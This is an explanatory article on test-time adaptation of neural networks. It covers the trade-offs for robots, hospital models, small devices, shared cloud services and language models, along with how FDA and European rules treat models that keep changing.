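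The result is encouraging, but each command had only five three-second trials. The group had also trained the simulated controllers on flat ground, without the varied conditions engineers often use to make controllers robust, so adaptation had more room to help. In simulation, the group made conditions steadily harder and then returned the robot to flat ground, where it immediately matched the original controller.

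A robot's actions also determine what it senses next, so an update that makes it stumble will fill its memory with data from stumbling. In a car, a classifier's errors don't affect what the camera sees next unless its predictions control the steering. Engineers would then need a way to restore the source model, using the scheduled resets or monitoring developed for long streams.

### A model at a new hospital

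A hospital usually receives a model without the scans used to train it, but it can often collect scans from its own machines before clinicians rely on the model. Source-free domain adaptation suits this case because staff can adapt the model once, test it on locally labelled cases and then freeze it. The hospital then uses the same weights for all later patients, so an undetected mistake can affect many diagnoses.

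The EEG study by Lee and colleagues shows why the hospital should test even a model that faces little apparent shift. Two of their datasets belonged to collections that the models had already seen in pretraining, so the main difference was between patients. Tent and SHOT still consistently worsened performance on both. Larger batches, up to 256 recordings, did not consistently help. Lee's group did not measure calibration, which is whether predictions given 80 per cent probability are correct 80 per cent of the time. Clinicians who rely on those probabilities would need that measurement, since Tent makes a model more confident whether or not it is right.

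A labelled local sample may still be a poor guide to how much adaptation to use. Wang and Li's group tried to choose the number of gradient steps per case in a study of heart and prostate scans. They measured harm as the share of the changed area that lay in regions where the error rose, averaged over cases. On the heart scans, this share was 24.2 per cent after one step, 16.4 after two, 12.9 after three and 17.7 after four.

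Three steps were therefore best on the heart scans, although two had worked best on the scans set aside for tuning. Three were also best on the prostate scans, although one had worked best in tuning. When the group repeatedly resampled the tuning and evaluation sets, the same setting was best on both in only 0.3 per cent of heart samples and 7.1 per cent of prostate samples. A hospital that checked only average accuracy would have missed the difference on the heart scans, where the average Dice score varied by only 0.002 between settings.

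Resetting the model after each patient would limit a bad update to one case, but it would also keep the model from gradually adapting to a new scanner. Whether a hospital should reset depends partly on whether staff can label enough scans to test updates that carry over between patients.

### A small device without memory for gradients

A cheap sensor may have enough memory to run a network but not to compute gradients. It can still update the means and variances in the normalisation layers by slowly mixing in values from new inputs, if the stream is varied enough. These means and variances take only about 0.2 MB for a ResNet-50.

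T3A is another option, since it changes only the classifier and needs no gradients. Lee and colleagues found that, of the three methods they tested, only T3A improved balanced accuracy on average at all three levels of shift, from new patients to a new kind of sensor. However, it has to store features for every class and can't repair features that no longer distinguish the classes.

Whether a device counts as small depends on the neural network it runs as well as its chip. The Go2 could compute gradients on board because its inputs were short lists of sensor readings. An image model on the same computer would need more memory for each input. A device's owner may rarely check its output, so a bad update can last for months. If the device stores the source averages in permanent memory, a daily reset takes almost no computation.

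### A cloud service with many customers

A cloud service has large batches and plenty of computing power, which suit Tent, but its inputs may come from customers with different cameras, subjects and conditions. If all customers share one set of persistent weights, one customer's pictures can change another's results.

For example, suppose the service distinguishes cats from dogs, and the only adjustable weights are two offsets added to the class scores. The model gives each of customer A's pictures a 0.9 probability of being a cat. With a step size of 0.1, each entropy minimisation update on these pictures raises the cat offset and lowers the dog offset by about 0.02. The model initially gives customer B's picture a 0.48 probability of being a cat, so it labels the picture a dog. After three updates on A's pictures, it labels the same picture a cat.

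In a full network, the effect depends on how well the gradients for the two inputs align, as with the two tasks in test-time training. Sharing helps when A and B both have foggy pictures. If only A's pictures are foggy, B may receive corrections it doesn't need. B may also get different answers for the same picture on different days, which makes errors hard to reproduce. Researchers have also shown that malicious inputs in a shared batch can change a model's predictions for other inputs.

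Shared weights may also carry private information. Consider a layer that multiplies a feature vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $z=Wa$. The gradient for one input is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,a^{\top}.$$

After a plain gradient step, each row of the change in $W$ is therefore a multiple of $a$. Someone with copies of the weights from before and after the update could recover the direction of the feature vector $a$ and perhaps infer something about the picture. Tent reveals less because it changes only scales and shifts, and batches mix many inputs. Customers who see only predictions have much less information than someone with the weights.

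Deletion is also difficult. If a customer withdraws a picture after a thousand later updates, subtracting its original gradient does not undo its influence, because the picture also changed the weights used to compute the later gradients. The service would have to restore a copy of the model from before the picture was used and repeat the later updates without it.

### Resets and separate adapters

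Resetting the model after every input prevents one request from influencing the next. Resetting after every batch protects later batches, but customers within a batch can still affect one another through shared gradients or batch normalisation statistics. To isolate them, the service must calculate gradients and statistics separately for each customer. Networks with group or layer normalisation already calculate the statistics separately for each input.

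The service can also keep a small set of changeable weights, called an adapter, for each customer and leave the rest of the network fixed. For a ResNet-50, one customer's scales, shifts, means and variances would take about 0.4 MB, compared with about 100 MB for a full copy of the network. Adapters for a million customers would take about 0.4 terabytes, compared with 100 for full copies. The server could still process images from different customers in one batch, applying each customer's scales and shifts to that customer's images.

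If each customer has a separate adapter, the service cannot use one customer's data to adapt the model for another. Someone who uploads ten holiday photographs a month supplies too little data for most persistent methods, while a factory with a fixed camera may supply thousands of similar images a day. The service could keep an adapter for the factory and use the source model for the occasional user. It would also have to protect and delete each adapter as it does other personal data.

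The table brings these choices together.

| System | Data at hand | How inputs arrive | Who shares the weights | Cost of a bad update | Settings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or robot | Source model, recent inputs, sometimes a critic or source statistics | One correlated stream with deadlines | No other machine | Physical harm, with later decisions also affected | Continual adaptation with a memory and a way to reset |
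| Hospital at a new site | Source model, collected scans, some local labels | Case by case, or as a collected set | All patients at the site | Wrong findings for many patients | Source-free adaptation followed by testing and freezing, or single-sample adaptation with resets |
| Small device | Source model, a few recent inputs | Usually one at a time | No other device | Errors that may go unnoticed for months | Online adaptation of averages or the classifier, without gradients |
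| Cloud service | Source model, large mixed batches | Many unrelated customers together | All customers, unless the service separates them | One customer's inputs alter another's results | Single-sample adaptation with resets, or persistent adaptation in separate adapters |

### What medical regulators require of a changing model

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes described in it without applying again. FDA staff emphasised in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that these plans are optional.

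FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for AI software should contain. In the plan, the maker lists the planned changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The 2025 edition has the same basic structure. The guidance is not binding, but it shows fairly clearly what reviewers look for.

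It also explicitly covers models that update automatically, which FDA calls "continuous learning". Their makers should state how often the model may change, whether every device will receive the same change or versions may differ between hospitals or patients, and what conditions justify a local change. FDA suggests limiting the range of automatic updates and recommends discussing them with the agency in advance.

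Before installing a change, the maker tests the modified model on data kept separate from training and tuning, using acceptance criteria set beforehand. The maker also compares it with both the original device and the latest modified version. If the change fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, they record the failure and do not install the change.

A hospital model that adapts once and then stays fixed fits this process well. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings. Its maker retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder, checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the model only at the relevant sites. The plan covers this, so the maker doesn't need to submit a new application. In another version of the example, the maker must submit one because it has to depart from the plan and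 use a different reference standard (the way of deciding which answers are correct).

Continual adaptation is much harder to test in this way, because it produces a new version after every update and the incoming data have no labels. Suppose a test must estimate a sensitivity of 90 per cent to within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. It needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.9\times0.1}{0.02^2}\approx864$$

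labelled cases of the disease. A maker could store such a set and run it automatically, but if thousands of updates had to pass the same test, those that survived would increasingly suit its particular cases. A stored test set from elsewhere also might not reveal an error that affects only the new hospital.

FDA also asks makers how users will see which version produced a result, how monitoring will detect changes in patient subgroups, and whether there is a plan to restore an earlier version. With continual adaptation, two patients scanned an hour apart may have results from different versions of the model. The hospital would need to store the weights, or enough information to reconstruct them, to investigate an error later.

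A maker might instead seek authorisation for a tightly bounded update procedure. For example, normalisation averages could move only within a tested range and automatically return to their source values at the boundary. This follows the FDA's advice on limits, though the maker tests each change before installing it in the FDA's examples, which cover patient monitors, skin images, ventilators, ultrasound and X-rays. Single-sample adaptation with resets is easier to assess. If its random choices are also fixed, the same scan always gives the same result, so a maker could arguably test the source model and its adaptation steps together as one fixed algorithm.

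European rules also favour static models. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an update may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment, the process for showing that a device meets the rules. Because of the cost, makers often leave the model unchanged after sale. The proposed reform would introduce change control plans, but only for changes that the maker can predict when applying. Fog on a car's camera is predictable in this sense, but a hospital may not know how its patients or equipment will change in five years.

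### Language models: the same choices

Language models can also adapt to one task, one text, a set of questions or one person. Some of these methods use labels or special training, so they do not meet the definition of fully test-time adaptation.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each ARC puzzle. In these puzzles, the solver must work out the rule that links a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to another grid. The group created practice problems by treating one of the example pairs as a question, and by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids. An eight-billion-parameter model solved 53 per cent of the public validation puzzles. Each adapter is used for only one puzzle, much as MEMO's updated weights are used for only one image, but the example pairs include correct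 answers, which MEMO never receives.

Fast weights usually last for one sequence. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), Sun, Li and colleagues replaced the memory inside a recurrent network with a small model that learns as the text arrives. In the simplest form, this model is a matrix $W$. For each token, or piece of text, the layer calculates a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, then trains $W$ to predict the value from the key:

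$$\ell_t=\|Wk_t-v_t\|^2,\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-2\eta\,(W_{t-1}k_t-v_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the first key has length 1 and $\eta=0.5$, the first update gives $W_1=v_1k_1^{\top}$. Multiplying $W_1$ by $k_1$ returns $v_1$, so the layer has stored the association. Each new sequence starts from the original $W$. Training the full network with these updates in place let it learn features that make them useful, whereas Tent adapts a network that was never trained for adaptation.

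Repeated training on an unlabelled question set is closer to SHOT. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question many times and treated the most common answer as correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that gave this answer. The method more than doubled the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

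The reward can strengthen a wrong answer, as entropy minimisation can. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first wins the vote, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to their scores is $(0.25,-0.15,-0.10)$, which raises the first answer's score even when that answer is wrong. Training on other questions can still correct some mistakes, because the model uses the same weights for all questions.

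In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Tan, Zeng and colleagues gave each user a separate adapter, trained on that user's past behaviour, while all users shared the base model. This is the same arrangement as a separate adapter for each cloud customer, except that the users' histories supplied training targets, which an unlabelled image stream does not.

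### Weight updates in products

There is little public evidence of products that update their weights from unlabelled inputs during use. The Go2 experiment, from a company laboratory, used a real robot but was a research trial. Firms may use such updates without describing them, particularly simple changes to normalisation averages.

Medical products provide clearer evidence because regulators require documentation. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI, reports that makers generally lock their models after authorisation. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. A locked model can still lose accuracy when patients or equipment change, and the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline because it is not a reportable event.

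*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Under a plan authorised by FDA, the maker retrained the model and evaluated it on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the maker also compared its results for patient subgroups with those of the previous version. This is periodic retraining followed by release, so the deployed model did not learn from each patient as it made a diagnosis.

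Niu and colleagues draw the same boundary in their survey, counting an improvement as test-time learning when it changes the active system during use. If inputs are saved for a later offline training run, the improvement counts as training, even though the data came from deployment. For example, a fleet of cars that uploads foggy images for next month's model is not performing test-time adaptation.

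Recommendation systems come closer, since some update their weights while serving users. *Monolith* (2022), by Liu, Zou and colleagues at ByteDance, describes a system that trains on recent user actions and sends some updated parameters to the serving model within minutes. However, these systems get labels from clicks and other responses soon after their predictions, while a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a post gets no such correction.

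Chatbots with memory usually keep the model's weights fixed. They can store notes or earlier conversations and add relevant text to a later prompt. If a user asks for shorter answers and the service saves that preference as text, the next reply may be shorter without any training. The service can show the note to the user, correct it or delete it without changing the model that everyone else uses.
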